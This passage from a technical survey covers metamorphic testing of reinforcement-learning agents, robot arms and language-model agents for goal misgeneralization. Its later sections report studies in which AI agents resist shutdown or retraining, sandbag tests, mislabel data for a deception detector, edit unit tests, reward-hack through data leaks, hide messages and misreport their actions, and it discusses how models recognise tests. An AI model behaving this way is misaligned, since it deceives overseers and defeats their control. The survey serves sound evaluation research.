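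## Comparing whole trajectories and setting tolerances

Most of the tests so far reduce a run to a single result, such as the cell where the mouse stops or whether the car crashes. A tester can also compare two whole runs, which may show that an agent reached the right place by a strange route. But two runs of a robot arm almost never match exactly, so the tester has to decide how large a difference counts as a violation, and the number of violations can depend mostly on that decision.

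### Measuring how far two runs differ

A run produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states, actions and rewards. In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with MDPMorph*, Li, Zheng and colleagues describe a tool that can compare two runs by any of the three. It can add up the distances between their states at each step, subtract one run's total reward from the other's, or measure how far the policy's probabilities for each action have shifted. Rewards are the least useful of these for identifying a goal, because a mouse that walks to the wrong corner and a mouse that stands still both earn nothing.

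Comparing states step by step has a drawback too, because it penalises differences in timing. Suppose a robot's hand moves along a line and is at 0, 1, 2 and 3 cm at successive steps. In another run it waits for one step and then makes the same movement, so its first four positions are 0, 0, 1 and 2 cm. The distances between the two runs at each step add up to 3 cm, even though the hand follows the same path.

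The Fréchet distance does not depend on timing. It is the length of the shortest leash that lets a person walk along one path while a dog walks along the other, if either can slow down or stop but neither can turn back. For the delayed hand, the distance is zero because the person can wait for the dog. If the hand instead swings 2 cm to one side halfway along, the distance is 2 cm.

The leash must still connect the person and the dog when they reach the ends of their paths, so if the Fréchet distance is small, the hand must have finished in nearly the same place both times. A large distance is harder to interpret because a detour anywhere along the path can cause it.

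### Nine relations meant for any agent

*MDPMorph* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes nine relations, in five groups, that don't depend on the details of a particular game. The last three columns of the table show the average share of mutants that each relation detected in three of the games described earlier.

| Relations | Follow-up case | Requirement | Cart Pole | LunarLander | BipedalWalker |
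|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.3 | Starting state changed slightly by noise, a shift or rescaling | Nearly the same first action | 0.74–0.77 | 0.84–0.88 | 0.79–0.94 |
| 2 | Same start, longer run | More total reward, by at least a threshold | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | Starting state changed slightly, as above | Nearly the same final states | 0.54–0.63 | 1.00 | 0.90–0.91 |
| 4 | Same start | Nearly the same states throughout | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
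| 5 | Same start | Nearly the same rewards throughout | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The averages over all nine relations are 0.73, 0.93 and 0.87. These figures were easy to reach because a mutant counted as detected if it failed at least one of the 100 pairs in a test suite, and most mutants succeeded at their task far less often than the original agent.

Relations 4 and 5 would be trivial if nothing were random, since the agent would repeat itself exactly. LunarLander has random wind, and Li, Zheng and colleagues added noise to the other two games, so the relations measure how much small disturbances change the agent's behavior. One mutant balanced the pole in its first run. In a second run from the same start, it kept pushing the cart the wrong way until the pole fell.

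The theoretical case for the relations rests on three assumptions. The agent must be deterministic and have no memory, so that it always takes the same action in the same state. Noise in the environment must be the only source of randomness. And the environment must be smooth, which means that small changes have limited effects:

‖P(s, a) − P(s′, a′)‖ ≤ L × (‖s − s′‖ + ‖a − a′‖)

Here P(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and L is a fixed number. The reward must obey a similar limit.

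Good behaviour can change abruptly even in a smooth environment. In Cart Pole the agent can only push left or right, so any sensible policy has a point where a tiny change in the pole's angle reverses the push. For games like this, relation 1 requires the same action before and after the change, so it would raise a false alarm there.

### Thresholds fitted to an agent assumed to be correct

MDPMorph can set the thresholds automatically. It starts each one at zero and runs 4,000 source cases on the original agent. The tool loosens the threshold whenever the agent breaks the relation and tightens it slightly otherwise. It also uses a set of mutants to check that the threshold still catches faults. After this training, the original agent broke no relations in any test, including those held back for evaluation.

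The procedure is designed to do this, because it counts every violation by the original agent as a false alarm. If that agent has the wrong goal, its behaviour still counts as correct under the fitted thresholds. Li, Zheng and colleagues therefore restrict the thresholds to regression testing, which checks whether a later version of a system has become worse.

The damage would be greatest for an expected-change relation. MDPMorph has no relation that moves a target, but suppose a tester fitted one in the same way to the corner-seeking mouse. The mouse takes the same path wherever the cheese is, so the minimum change required would be zero and the mouse would pass. If the tester also fitted an upper limit, it would be close to zero, and a retrained mouse that followed the cheese would fail.

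The nine existing relations would probably also miss the corner-seeker, because none of them moves the target and the source cases come from the range of starting states used in training.

A tester can set tolerances without having an agent they trust. For a no-change relation, the tester can run the source case many times and measure how much the agent's behavior varies when nothing has changed. For an expected-change relation, the task should determine the minimum change. For example, if the cheese moves four squares, a mouse that reaches it in both runs must finish four squares from its earlier endpoint.

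### Robot arms that follow written instructions

Valle and colleagues compared trajectories from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. They tested five models (OpenVLA, π0, SpatialVLA, GR00T-N1.5 and EO-1) on four simulated tasks: picking up an object, moving it near another, putting it on another, and putting it inside another. Four of their five relations are the no-change and moved-target ones described earlier, and the fifth is for negated instructions. In the table, d is the Fréchet distance between the two paths of the robot's hand.

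| Change | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Replace the verb with a synonym | d ≤ δ |
| Add irrelevant objects away from the target | d ≤ δ |
| Make the scene slightly brighter or darker | d ≤ δ |
| Negate the instruction | d ≥ δ |
| Move the target by Δp | α × ‖Δp‖ ≤ d ≤ β × ‖Δp‖ |

The experiment started from 1,864 successful robot runs and used five follow-up cases for each, giving 9,320 pairs. The simulator's own success check also ran on every follow-up case. In the picking task, for example, the arm must hold the object at least 2 cm up for five consecutive frames. The robots failed the simulator's check in 4,295 follow-up cases, or 46%.

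The next table, calculated from their totals, compares the two kinds of verdict at three tolerances.

| Tolerance | Pairs that broke a relation | Share of all pairs | Share where the success check failed | Share where the success check passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 7,182 | 77% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.2 m | 4,510 | 48% | 59% | 40% |
| 0.3 m | 2,300 | 25% | 33% | 18% |

The overall rates are poor estimates of how often the robots misbehave, because they mostly reflect how Valle and colleagues chose the tolerances. They set them at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in preliminary results. If 20% of distances are below 0.1 m, about 80% of pairs will exceed that tolerance however well or badly the robots behave. The observed rates of 77%, 48% and 25% are close to the 80%, 50% and 20% that this choice alone would produce. The match needn't be exact, partly because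 the relations for negation and moved targets work differently.

The last two columns show that violations were more common when the robot also failed its task, but not by much. At 0.2 m, the relations missed 1,776 failures that the success check caught and flagged 1,991 cases that passed it.

Adding irrelevant objects caused the most violations in most combinations of model and task. Two experts watched videos of a sample of 192 failures and described them. The success check mainly detected unfinished tasks and actions in the wrong order, while the relations more often detected roundabout movements, unsteady control and collisions. These problems are useful to know about, but few of them concern the robot's goal, so the relations for moved targets and negated instructions are worth examining more closely.

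### Moving the object

On their project page, Valle and colleagues show an arm that picked up a bottle, picked it up again after they had moved it 10 cm, and still broke the relation. If the hand finished at the bottle both times, the Fréchet distance between the two paths must have been about 10 cm or more. The path therefore probably changed too much rather than too little, which suggests clumsy movement instead of a wrong goal. They label another violation a reachability failure. If the arm physically couldn't reach the new position, that violation isn't evidence about its goal either.

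In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) studied ten tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. In six of them, the target is in exactly the same place in all 50 standard starting states, so success in those states can't distinguish an arm that goes to the object from one that goes to the usual place. They used another model to check that the task was still possible when the target was moved.

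Ide and colleagues moved the target by 4 to 12 cm and changed nothing else. They kept the 27 of 50 combinations of task and movement in which a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time. Two of the models they tested, X-VLA and π0.5, succeeded about 98% of the time in the standard states. With the target moved, π0.5 succeeded 89.5% of the time and X-VLA only 22.1%. In one task, moving the target 8 cm reduced X-VLA's success rate from 100% to 0%.

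These success rates aren't enough to conclude that X-VLA's goal is the usual place, because they don't show where the arm went. Ide and colleagues also say that their experiments don't identify the mechanism. X-VLA might have reached for the old position, replayed a memorised movement, or detected the new position but fumbled the grasp. Recording where the hand ended up would help to distinguish these explanations.

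A setting outside the network can also make an agent appear to have a wrong goal. These models predict a series of actions from each camera view, and the operator chooses how many the robot carries out before it looks again. π0.5 succeeded on 40.2% of the moved targets when it carried out its default of 50 actions before looking again, and on 89.5% when it carried out ten. The network was the same in both cases, so most of those failures weren't caused by a fixed preference for the old position. X-VLA's success rate stayed at about 22% whether it carried out 30 actions or ten.

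Further training can make an agent worse without affecting its standard score. After Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on one task, it still succeeded in all the standard states, but its success rate with moved targets fell from 93.3% to 34.7%.

*RageVLA* (2026) shows how a tester can check which information a robot arm uses. The arm's policy receives a list of detected objects and their positions. When the researchers gave each object another object's position, success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. When they removed the list, success stayed at 96.5%. Someone who tried only the removal, and only in familiar layouts, might have wrongly concluded that the policy never used the list.

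### Changing and negating the instruction

A tester can also change the target by changing the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. In nearly all the runs, the arm still carried out the original action on the original object. As with the maze agents that reached the wrong object, this is better evidence of a wrong goal than a low success rate would be.

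Ide and colleagues got the opposite result in a group of ten tasks that share one scene. When they gave a model the instruction for a different task, it completed the requested task in 75.8% to 98.8% of runs, depending on the model, and never completed the original one. The training data may explain the difference, because a model can do well in training without using the instruction if each scene goes with one task, but not if ten tasks share a scene. Even with a shared scene, a model may not follow a new instruction. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that when its policy failed on altered tasks, it usually went back to the task it had trained on.

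Negation is a harder test of the same ability. Valle and colleagues require the path to change by at least δ when, for example, "pick" becomes "don't pick". This relation correctly fails an arm that ignores the negation and repeats its movement, but it passes an arm that picks up the forbidden object by a different route. A larger δ is also stricter here, rather than looser, because it requires a bigger change. Valle and colleagues call 0.1 m their strict setting and make no exception for negation, so the violation rates for negation are hard to compare with the others.

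Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, avoid these problems by specifying what the arm should do. They pair an ordinary instruction with an instruction that excludes something, such as one to place any food except the chips on a plate. Both use the same scene and require the same skills, and the arm succeeds only if it finishes the task and respects the exclusion.

After training only on ordinary instructions, π0.5 succeeded on 92.77% of ordinary instructions and 2.60% of negated ones. On a physical robot, the rates were 91.6% and 12.4%. Confusion about which object to take would not explain such low rates on negated instructions. In the food example, two of the three foods are acceptable, so an arm that chose at random would succeed about two-thirds of the time. Success near zero suggests that the arm was going for the object it had been told to avoid, although a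 count of which objects it picked up would show whether it was.

Li, Sun and colleagues then added a few small layers to the network and trained only those, leaving the part that generates the movements unchanged. Success on negated instructions rose to 88.45% and success on ordinary ones barely changed, so the arm evidently already had the skill. This meets the condition Shah and colleagues set for goal misgeneralization, that a little further tuning should be enough for the agent to do the intended task. Li, Sun and colleagues describe the fault as a failure to understand negation. Treating it as a proxy goal, "go to whatever the instruction names", is an inference.

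### Deciding when the results vary from run to run

If the agent or its environment is random, a single pair of runs can break a relation by chance. Zheng and colleagues note that studies of language models often run each case only once or a few times, and they call for repeated runs and significance tests.

Guderlei and Mayer proposed a method for this, statistical metamorphic testing. Yoo, in *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, sets it out for programs that search for good solutions partly at random:

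1. Make the follow-up case from the source case.
2. Run the program N times on each.
3. Use a statistical test to check whether the two sets of results could have the same average.
4. Report a likely fault if the test rejects that hypothesis.

Yoo's program chose which features to include in a piece of software within a budget. Listing the features in a different order shouldn't affect the quality of its choices. To compare the results from the original and reordered lists, Yoo used Wilcoxon's rank-sum test, which ranks all the results together and checks whether one set has unusually high ranks. The test gives a probable verdict on the whole set of runs. As *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) points out, a statistical oracle can't decide whether any single test passed.

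For an agent that either succeeds or fails, the calculation is short. Suppose it succeeds in 90 of 100 runs of the source case and 78 of 100 runs of the follow-up case, and the relation requires equal success rates. The combined success rate is 168/200, or 0.84. If the two true rates were equal, the typical size of a chance difference (the standard error) would be

√(0.84 × 0.16 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.052

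The observed difference of 0.12 is about 2.3 times the standard error. A difference at least that big would arise by chance about 2% of the time, so it counts as a violation at the usual 5% level.

The 95% confidence interval for the true drop runs from about 2 to 22 percentage points. A tester who had decided in advance to tolerate a drop of 5 points couldn't tell from these runs whether the true drop was larger. The test also doesn't show whether the 22 failed runs ended at the target's old position.

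Using the same random seeds in both cases can make the test more sensitive. Only the seeds with different outcomes then matter. Suppose 12 seeds led to success in the source case and failure in the follow-up case, and none did the reverse. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of all 12 going the same way would be about 0.0005. If 20 seeds went one way and 8 the other, the totals would still be 90 and 78, but the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 0.04. Pairing helps only if the same seed produces the same chance events in both cases. An extra object in the scene, for example, may change the order in which the simulator uses its random numbers.

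Too few runs make the test easy to pass. If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs of one case and 16 of 20 runs of the other, a difference at least that large would arise by chance nearly 40% of the time. The agent would pass under Yoo's procedure, although the test had little chance of detecting a 10-point drop. Very large numbers of runs cause the opposite problem. With 10,000 runs of each case, a fall from 90% to 89% would be statistically significant, even if it were too small to matter. The tester therefore needs a tolerance as well as a significance test.

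A tester can also use a statistical test to decide how many passes are enough. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) uses one to support the claim that follow-up cases pass with at least a chosen probability. For example, if an agent passes 59 independent follow-up cases in a row, the tester can reject at the 5% level the hypothesis that it passes less than 95% of the time. That conclusion applies only to follow-up cases of the kind the tester sampled.

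False alarms become more likely when a tester checks many relations. At the 5% level, an agent that satisfies nine relations still has a 37% chance of appearing to break at least one, if the tests are independent. With 20 relations, the chance is 64%. The simple Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of relations. With nine relations, a difference then counts as a violation only if the probability of one at least that large arising by chance is below about 0.56%, so the drop from 90 to 78 no longer counts. If the tester doubled the runs and got 180 successes out of 200 against 156 out of 200, that probability would fall to about 0.1%, and the drop would count again.

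## Paired tests of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a calendar, a booking system or a code editor, and use the results to choose its next step. Like the robot arms in the previous section, it follows written instructions, but two good runs may have little in common. The agent may search for flights twice in one run and once in the other, and word its final message differently each time. These differences don't matter if the right passenger ends up with the right seat. A paired test should therefore compare the final state of the world, such as the reservations, the calendar or the files.

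### Rewording the task

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, applies this idea under the name "action metamorphic relations". The tester rewords the instruction and requires the same verdict on the final state:

v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀)

Here S₀ is the starting state, S_f and S′_f are the final states after the original and the reworded instruction, and v is 1 if the final state meets the goal and 0 if it doesn't.

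Gupta used 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. In a sample travel task, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. Flight BA-200 costs 500 and flight AA-500 costs 300, so a run succeeds if Bob has a confirmed seat on AA-500. The light rewordings used synonyms, other date formats and a different order of requirements. The stronger ones also used paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through.

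Agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.88% of runs with the original instructions and 88.12% with the stronger rewordings. For GPT-4o, the rates were 95% and 88.75%. Each model had 160 runs at each level of rewording, so Gemini's failures rose from 5 to 19. Half of the runs also included simulated tool faults, such as timeouts.

These tests don't need a metamorphic relation, because v already contains the right answer. The relation as written would also accept an agent that failed both times, which may be why Gupta reports success rates instead of violations. A tester who didn't have the right answer could compare the two final states directly and require the same booking in both.

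Most of the failures Gupta describes look like capability failures, such as leaving out payment details or giving up after a tool rejected a request. Support agents also sometimes closed tickets they should have passed to senior staff. They may have been pursuing a proxy goal of clearing the list, but they may equally have misunderstood the rules for passing tickets on.

Rewording alone can't settle such questions. An agent that always booked the last flight on the list would pass every version of the Paris task. Swapping the two prices would expose it, because the booking should then change to BA-200. This check uses an expected-change relation on the final state, which Gupta doesn't include.

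Current models may also be much less sensitive to wording than the two that Gupta tested. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and found the sure payment at which each model was indifferent. They worded the question in 37 ways. Across the most stable 80% of versions, that payment varied by at most 0.004 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and by 0.86 tokens for Claude Opus 5. The models had no tools, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between bets may not predict what agents do. But if stability under rewording is becoming normal, passing a rewording test is even weaker evidence about an agent's goal.

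### A key that opens nothing

One experiment with a language-model agent closely resembles the maze games in earlier sections. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grid, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how well the agent moved.

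They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. In a different grid, where two routes to the goal were equally short, it took the route with the key 67.3% of the time.

The wrong goal here would be "collect keys", as in the keys-and-chests game. But the prompt explains what keys are for, so the agent may have thought it would need one. The second grid is also weak evidence of harm. The agent reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, and a four-point gap in about 100 pairs could easily be chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Whatever the cause, the agent satisfied four no-change relations and still reacted to an object that should have been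 irrelevant.

### Changing who bears the cost

Another kind of pair keeps the task the same and changes who gains or loses from it. An agent that serves only the person it works for should act the same way whether the agent itself or someone else loses.

In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in conversations where a simulated person gives the agent a decision to make about itself. They count it as self-preservation if an agent acts to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. They use four matched pairs to check whether the agent's own interests explain the behaviour. For comparison, the table also reports the same measure of resistance for versions where the agent has nothing to lose.

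| Task | First version | Second version | Resistance, first version | Resistance, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts to train a detector of deception | The detector will monitor the agent | It will monitor another agent or a person | 21% | 7% |
| Take a short knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's deletion | The score changes nothing | 24% | 5% |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | The memory holds a free clinic's only notes | It holds no such notes | 54% | 10% |
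| Tag the services that should survive a cost cut | The rule would remove an ordinary tool | The rule would remove the agent | 64% | 51% |

In the first two tasks, the agents mislabelled transcripts or gave wrong answers on purpose more often when honest work would have bad consequences for them. The wrong goal would be to stay in operation, unmonitored. General carelessness can't explain the difference, because it would affect both versions of each task. But an agent acting out a familiar story about a machine that resists deletion might produce the same result, since only one version of the knowledge test contains that story.

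The other two tasks show how misleading a single version can be. Agents broke the rule in 51% of runs to save themselves from the cost cut and in 64% of runs to save an ordinary tool. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the agents may just have been reluctant to remove a working service, even though the first rate alone would look like strong evidence of self-preservation. In the memory task, concern for the clinic's patients is an obvious innocent explanation, although the agents only needed to tell the person about the notes.

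Zhang and colleagues also changed one feature at a time in 12 longer scenarios. When the agent faced permanent deletion, in 24% of runs it showed self-preservation and the necessary step never happened. This fell to 12% when the agent faced only a restricted mode. The change altered several sentences, so the effect can only be attributed to the rewrite as a whole.

Another comparison helps test whether agents are trying to please a grader. In one version nobody would see what the agent had done, and in the other a regulator or outside reviewer would receive the full log. An agent that behaved well only for an audience should do much better in the second version. The rate of blocked outcomes was only 4 points lower with a reviewer, which could be chance.

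The same experiments show why the tester should check what the agent did rather than rely on what it said. The agent's words matched its actions in only 43% of the runs with self-preservation. In 35% it promised the necessary step and never took it, and in 9% it claimed to have taken a step that it hadn't. Checking which tools the agent called isn't enough either. In 13% of these runs the agent called the expected tool but altered what it submitted, for example by leaving important facts out of a report. The final state therefore has to include the report's contents as well as its existence.

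### Making the score and the task disagree

A coding agent usually earns a good score by doing the job well, so its ordinary work can't show whether its goal is the score or the job. To distinguish the two, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, so that they contradicted the written specification. If the specification implies that f(2) is 4, the altered test might require 5. An agent that follows the specification should pass the original tests and fail the altered ones, so every pass on the altered version is a form of cheating.

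On realistic software tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions in which one value in a test was altered. It passed 54% of the versions that included both the altered test and the original, which no consistent program could satisfy together. An agent that passed may have had the wrong goal of making the tests pass, or it may have taken the tests as a more exact statement of what the user wanted.

Zhong and colleagues tested how much the instructions mattered by using four prompts on short programming problems with tests that conflicted with the specification. The loosest prompt told the agent to follow the specification and pass all tests. The strictest told it to stop and report any conflicting test. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the loosest prompt to 1% under the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%, so unclear instructions caused much of the cheating on these problems.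 On the larger software tasks, a strict prompt only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

Letting the agents submit a message asking for human help had a bigger effect there. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This counts against the most alarming reading of GPT-5's behaviour, because an agent determined to pass by any means would have ignored the offer. Confusion about the instructions doesn't explain all the cheating, however, since the Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, which every prompt had forbidden in capital letters.

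The models in that study are now more than a year old. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested seven newer agents on machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut. In one task, the agent has to predict a number for each record, and each record belongs to an entity such as a user or device:

y = β·x + b + noise

The agent can learn β, which links the features x to the answer y. The offset b varies by entity and is unrelated to the features. But the same entities appear in the training data and the public test set, so the agent can recover b by looking up their past answers. In a hidden test set all the entities are new, so the agent has no past answers to look up.

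Scoring one program on both test sets gives a paired test. A legitimate program should do about equally well on both, while one that relies on the shortcut should do much worse on the hidden set. Two AI judges classed 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking, which means raising the score illegitimately. In the prediction tasks, the typical gap in error was 1.005 for runs classed this way and 0.012 for the rest. The judges saw the hidden scores, so the gap does not independently confirm their classifications.

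Prasad and colleagues tested whether the agents took shortcuts because the basic prompt asked them only to improve the public score. They ran half the tasks with an added rule that warned against overlapping entities and other shortcuts. The hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Six of the seven agents also showed that they had noticed the problem in at least 88% of the runs that both judges classed as hacking. Ignorance of the shortcut is therefore a poor explanation for those six agents' behavior, and a misread instruction is a weak one for the runs with the added rule. The results fit the goal of raising the score better than the goal of building a model that works on new data.

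### Would the misbehaviour achieve anything?

An agent that misbehaves to achieve a goal should misbehave less when doing so wouldn't achieve it. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) included this comparison in *Propensity Inference*, a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the model. They varied 12 features independently and collected more than 600,000 runs from 23 models.

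Whether the act would achieve its purpose made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences. They add that the models may have missed this information, because the scenarios often conveyed it more subtly than they conveyed threats.

A conflict between the model's goals and those of the people around it had a much larger effect, especially on recent Claude models, but this effect also had a competing explanation. In one scenario, the models were supposed to send an urgent email about buying computer chips. When the conflict was present, they often asked the user for clarification instead. The study counted this as unsanctioned behaviour, but asking may be a sensible response to a tense situation.

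The study also identifies a way that building pairs can bias the comparison. If a tester adjusts a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, and then deletes the threat, the misbehaviour will probably become rarer even if the threat had no effect. This is because the tester selected a version in which misbehaviour happened to be common. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted their scenarios using random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

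### Agents that recognise tests

A pair is also weaker evidence if one version looks more artificial than the other, because the agent may be reacting to signs of a test and not to the feature that the tester meant to change. This could hide a wrong goal if agents behave better when they suspect a test, or create the appearance of one if they play along with an obviously invented story. Published evidence on how recognising a test affects behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites some studies in which it changed behaviour noticeably, in different directions for different models, and another in which the effects were small at most.

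The simplest check is to count how often models mention being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues did this for three Claude 4.5 models and calculated how each feature of a scenario changed the odds of a mention. Goal conflicts and threats raised the odds by a factor of about two at most. Human oversight and whether the act would work had effects of similar size. So even their carefully controlled changes made some scenarios look more like tests than others.

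However, models don't always mention what they have noticed. Donnelly and colleagues report figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions. A tester who counted only mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

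Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, compared simulated coding sessions with real ones. They took tasks from their own institute's use of Claude Code, a coding assistant, and reran them in a simulator. They showed models one real and one simulated session and asked which was more likely to be a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the tasks were the same, this comparison checks whether the simulator itself reveals the test. When the simulated sessions instead contained an opportunity to sabotage safety research, the models could tell them apart from real ones, so the task was revealing the test.

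A tester could apply the same method to a pair by asking the model which half looks more like a test. A nearly even split in its answers would be reassuring. This extension is an inference from the work of Souly and colleagues, who used the method mainly to judge their simulator.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. Finding out whether a model recognised one particular test is harder. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a special symbol whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They used the symbol to check three families of methods for reading the model's activity, and none was reliable.

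As a more practical check, Zhang and colleagues told the agents outright that they were in an evaluation, and self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%. In 95% of Kimi K3's runs and 98% of Qwen3.8-27B's, the model wrote in its private reasoning that the situation was probably a test, yet the two models still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of runs. This is good evidence that recognising the test wasn't the main cause of the behaviour. The figures are for each model as a whole, though, so they don't show whether the two halves of a matched pair looked equally artificial.

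Adding the same announcement to both versions would help show whether a difference in suspicion explains the gap between them. Suppose an agent cheats in 30% of runs of the first version and 10% of runs of the second. If the rates become 27% and 9% after the announcement, a difference in suspicion is unlikely to explain the gap. If both fall to 9%, the original gap may have arisen because the second version already looked like a test, or because the agent cheats only when it thinks nobody is checking, which would itself be a serious finding.

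### Goal misgeneralization as a target

A literature search found no study that explicitly uses metamorphic tests to detect goal misgeneralization in language-model agents. Zheng and colleagues cover agents in their survey of 93 studies, but the main concerns they list are hallucination, fairness, robustness and the reliability of code. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) presents metamorphic tests of whether an agent's reasoning stays stable under changes that preserve meaning. Reading the paired experiments above as tests for a wrong goal is therefore an inference.

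A broken relation may also have a cause other than goal misgeneralization. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralization separately from two other failures of such agents. In specification gaming, the agent satisfies the stated measure while defeating its purpose, for example by marking a task complete without solving it. An agent can also misread an instruction; it might delete files still in use because their names contain the word "old". Much of the behaviour in *BAITBENCH* fits specification gaming, because the prompt told the agents to raise the public score.

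To show goal misgeneralization, the tester would also need to know about the agent's training. In the coin game, the researchers knew that the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. Outside testers seldom know which situations a commercial language model was trained on or what was rewarded. They can show that an agent pursues passing tests at the expense of the specification, but not that passing tests and meeting the specification went together in training. A developer with access to the training tasks could check that, and then build test pairs around whatever had reliably accompanied reward.

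## How to choose the relations

Software testers have been publishing systematic ways to find relations since 2008. *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counted 75 papers on the subject up to the end of 2023, 57 of them from 2019 onwards. Most of these methods are designed to catch as many faults as possible, of any kind. A tester looking for a wrong goal needs relations that distinguish the intended goal from particular proxies, and may need several sources to find them.

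### Where relations come from

The rules of the task are the most direct source of relations. Li, Liu and colleagues describe a framework by Deng and colleagues that turns traffic rules written in ordinary language into relations for driving systems. For example, if the tester adds a stop sign, the car should stop. The tester has to know the rule and its exceptions, and should think about which proxies the relation could catch. A car that had learned to follow the vehicle in front would pass the stop sign test whenever that vehicle stopped at the sign.

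Symmetries are another common source of relations. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) mentions a fault in Google Maps that testers found by swapping the start and destination of a journey. To use a symmetry, the tester must know what breaks it, such as one-way streets or gravity. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that testers usually guess relations or mine them from data, which leaves their validity uncertain, but that symmetry and related theory supply provably valid relations in mathematical optimization. Few tasks for agents have relations that can be proved valid in this way.

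A symmetry can also reveal one proxy but not another. If the tester mirrors a whole level of the coin game, an agent that always runs right will miss the coin, but an agent that heads for the end wall will still reach the coin because the wall moves with it.

To use a relaxation, such as removing a wall from a maze, the tester must know that the change can't make the task harder and be able to tell whether the agent achieved the intended goal.

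Pattern catalogues give the general form of a relation, and the tester fills in the details. Li, Liu and colleagues cite a catalogue for web services by Segura and colleagues, which lists six ways outputs can be related, such as one being a subset of the other. Valle and colleagues derive their relations for robot arms from two patterns, one for no-change and one for expected-change relations. To use these patterns, the tester has to know which objects are irrelevant and how the path depends on the target. The patterns help a tester remember to write both kinds of relation, but the tester still has to choose which feature of the scene to vary.

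Some programs find relations by running a system on many inputs and searching for an equation that always holds. Li, Liu and colleagues warn that relations found this way may be invalid if the system is faulty. This would be a serious problem in a test for wrong goals, because a program searching the corner-seeking mouse's behaviour would find that moving the cheese never changes where the mouse ends up, and would record that fault as a relation.

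The best source of relations is probably a list of features that coincided with the goal in training. This is an inference from the experiments on goal misgeneralization. To make the list, the tester needs to know what the training levels contained. For each feature, the tester can either move the target away from it or put the feature elsewhere without the target.

Li, Liu and colleagues also describe METRIC, a software-testing method that could make this systematic. The tester divides each property of the input into non-overlapping choices and lists the valid combinations. For each pair of combinations, the tester asks whether the two outputs must be related in some definite way. If four yes-or-no features always accompanied the target in training, then training contained only one of their 16 combinations, and the other 15 are possible follow-up cases.

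### Asking a language model for relations

Writing relations by hand takes time and expertise, so researchers have asked language models to propose them. Luu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for relations for nine systems. According to Zheng and colleagues, it proposed some correct ones, but many were vague, unjustifiable or wrong. Zheng and colleagues warn that a "validity bottleneck" may partly replace the difficulty of automating the work, because models can propose relations that sound plausible but are invalid, incomplete or ambiguous.

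More structured methods seem to do better. Zheng and colleagues describe SVPrompt-MR, in which the model checks its own proposals and experts' feedback improves the prompts. For a program used in thermal-hydraulic safety design, the method found all 44 relations that experts had identified and 24 more. That is impressive, but it doesn't show what share of the method's proposals were good.

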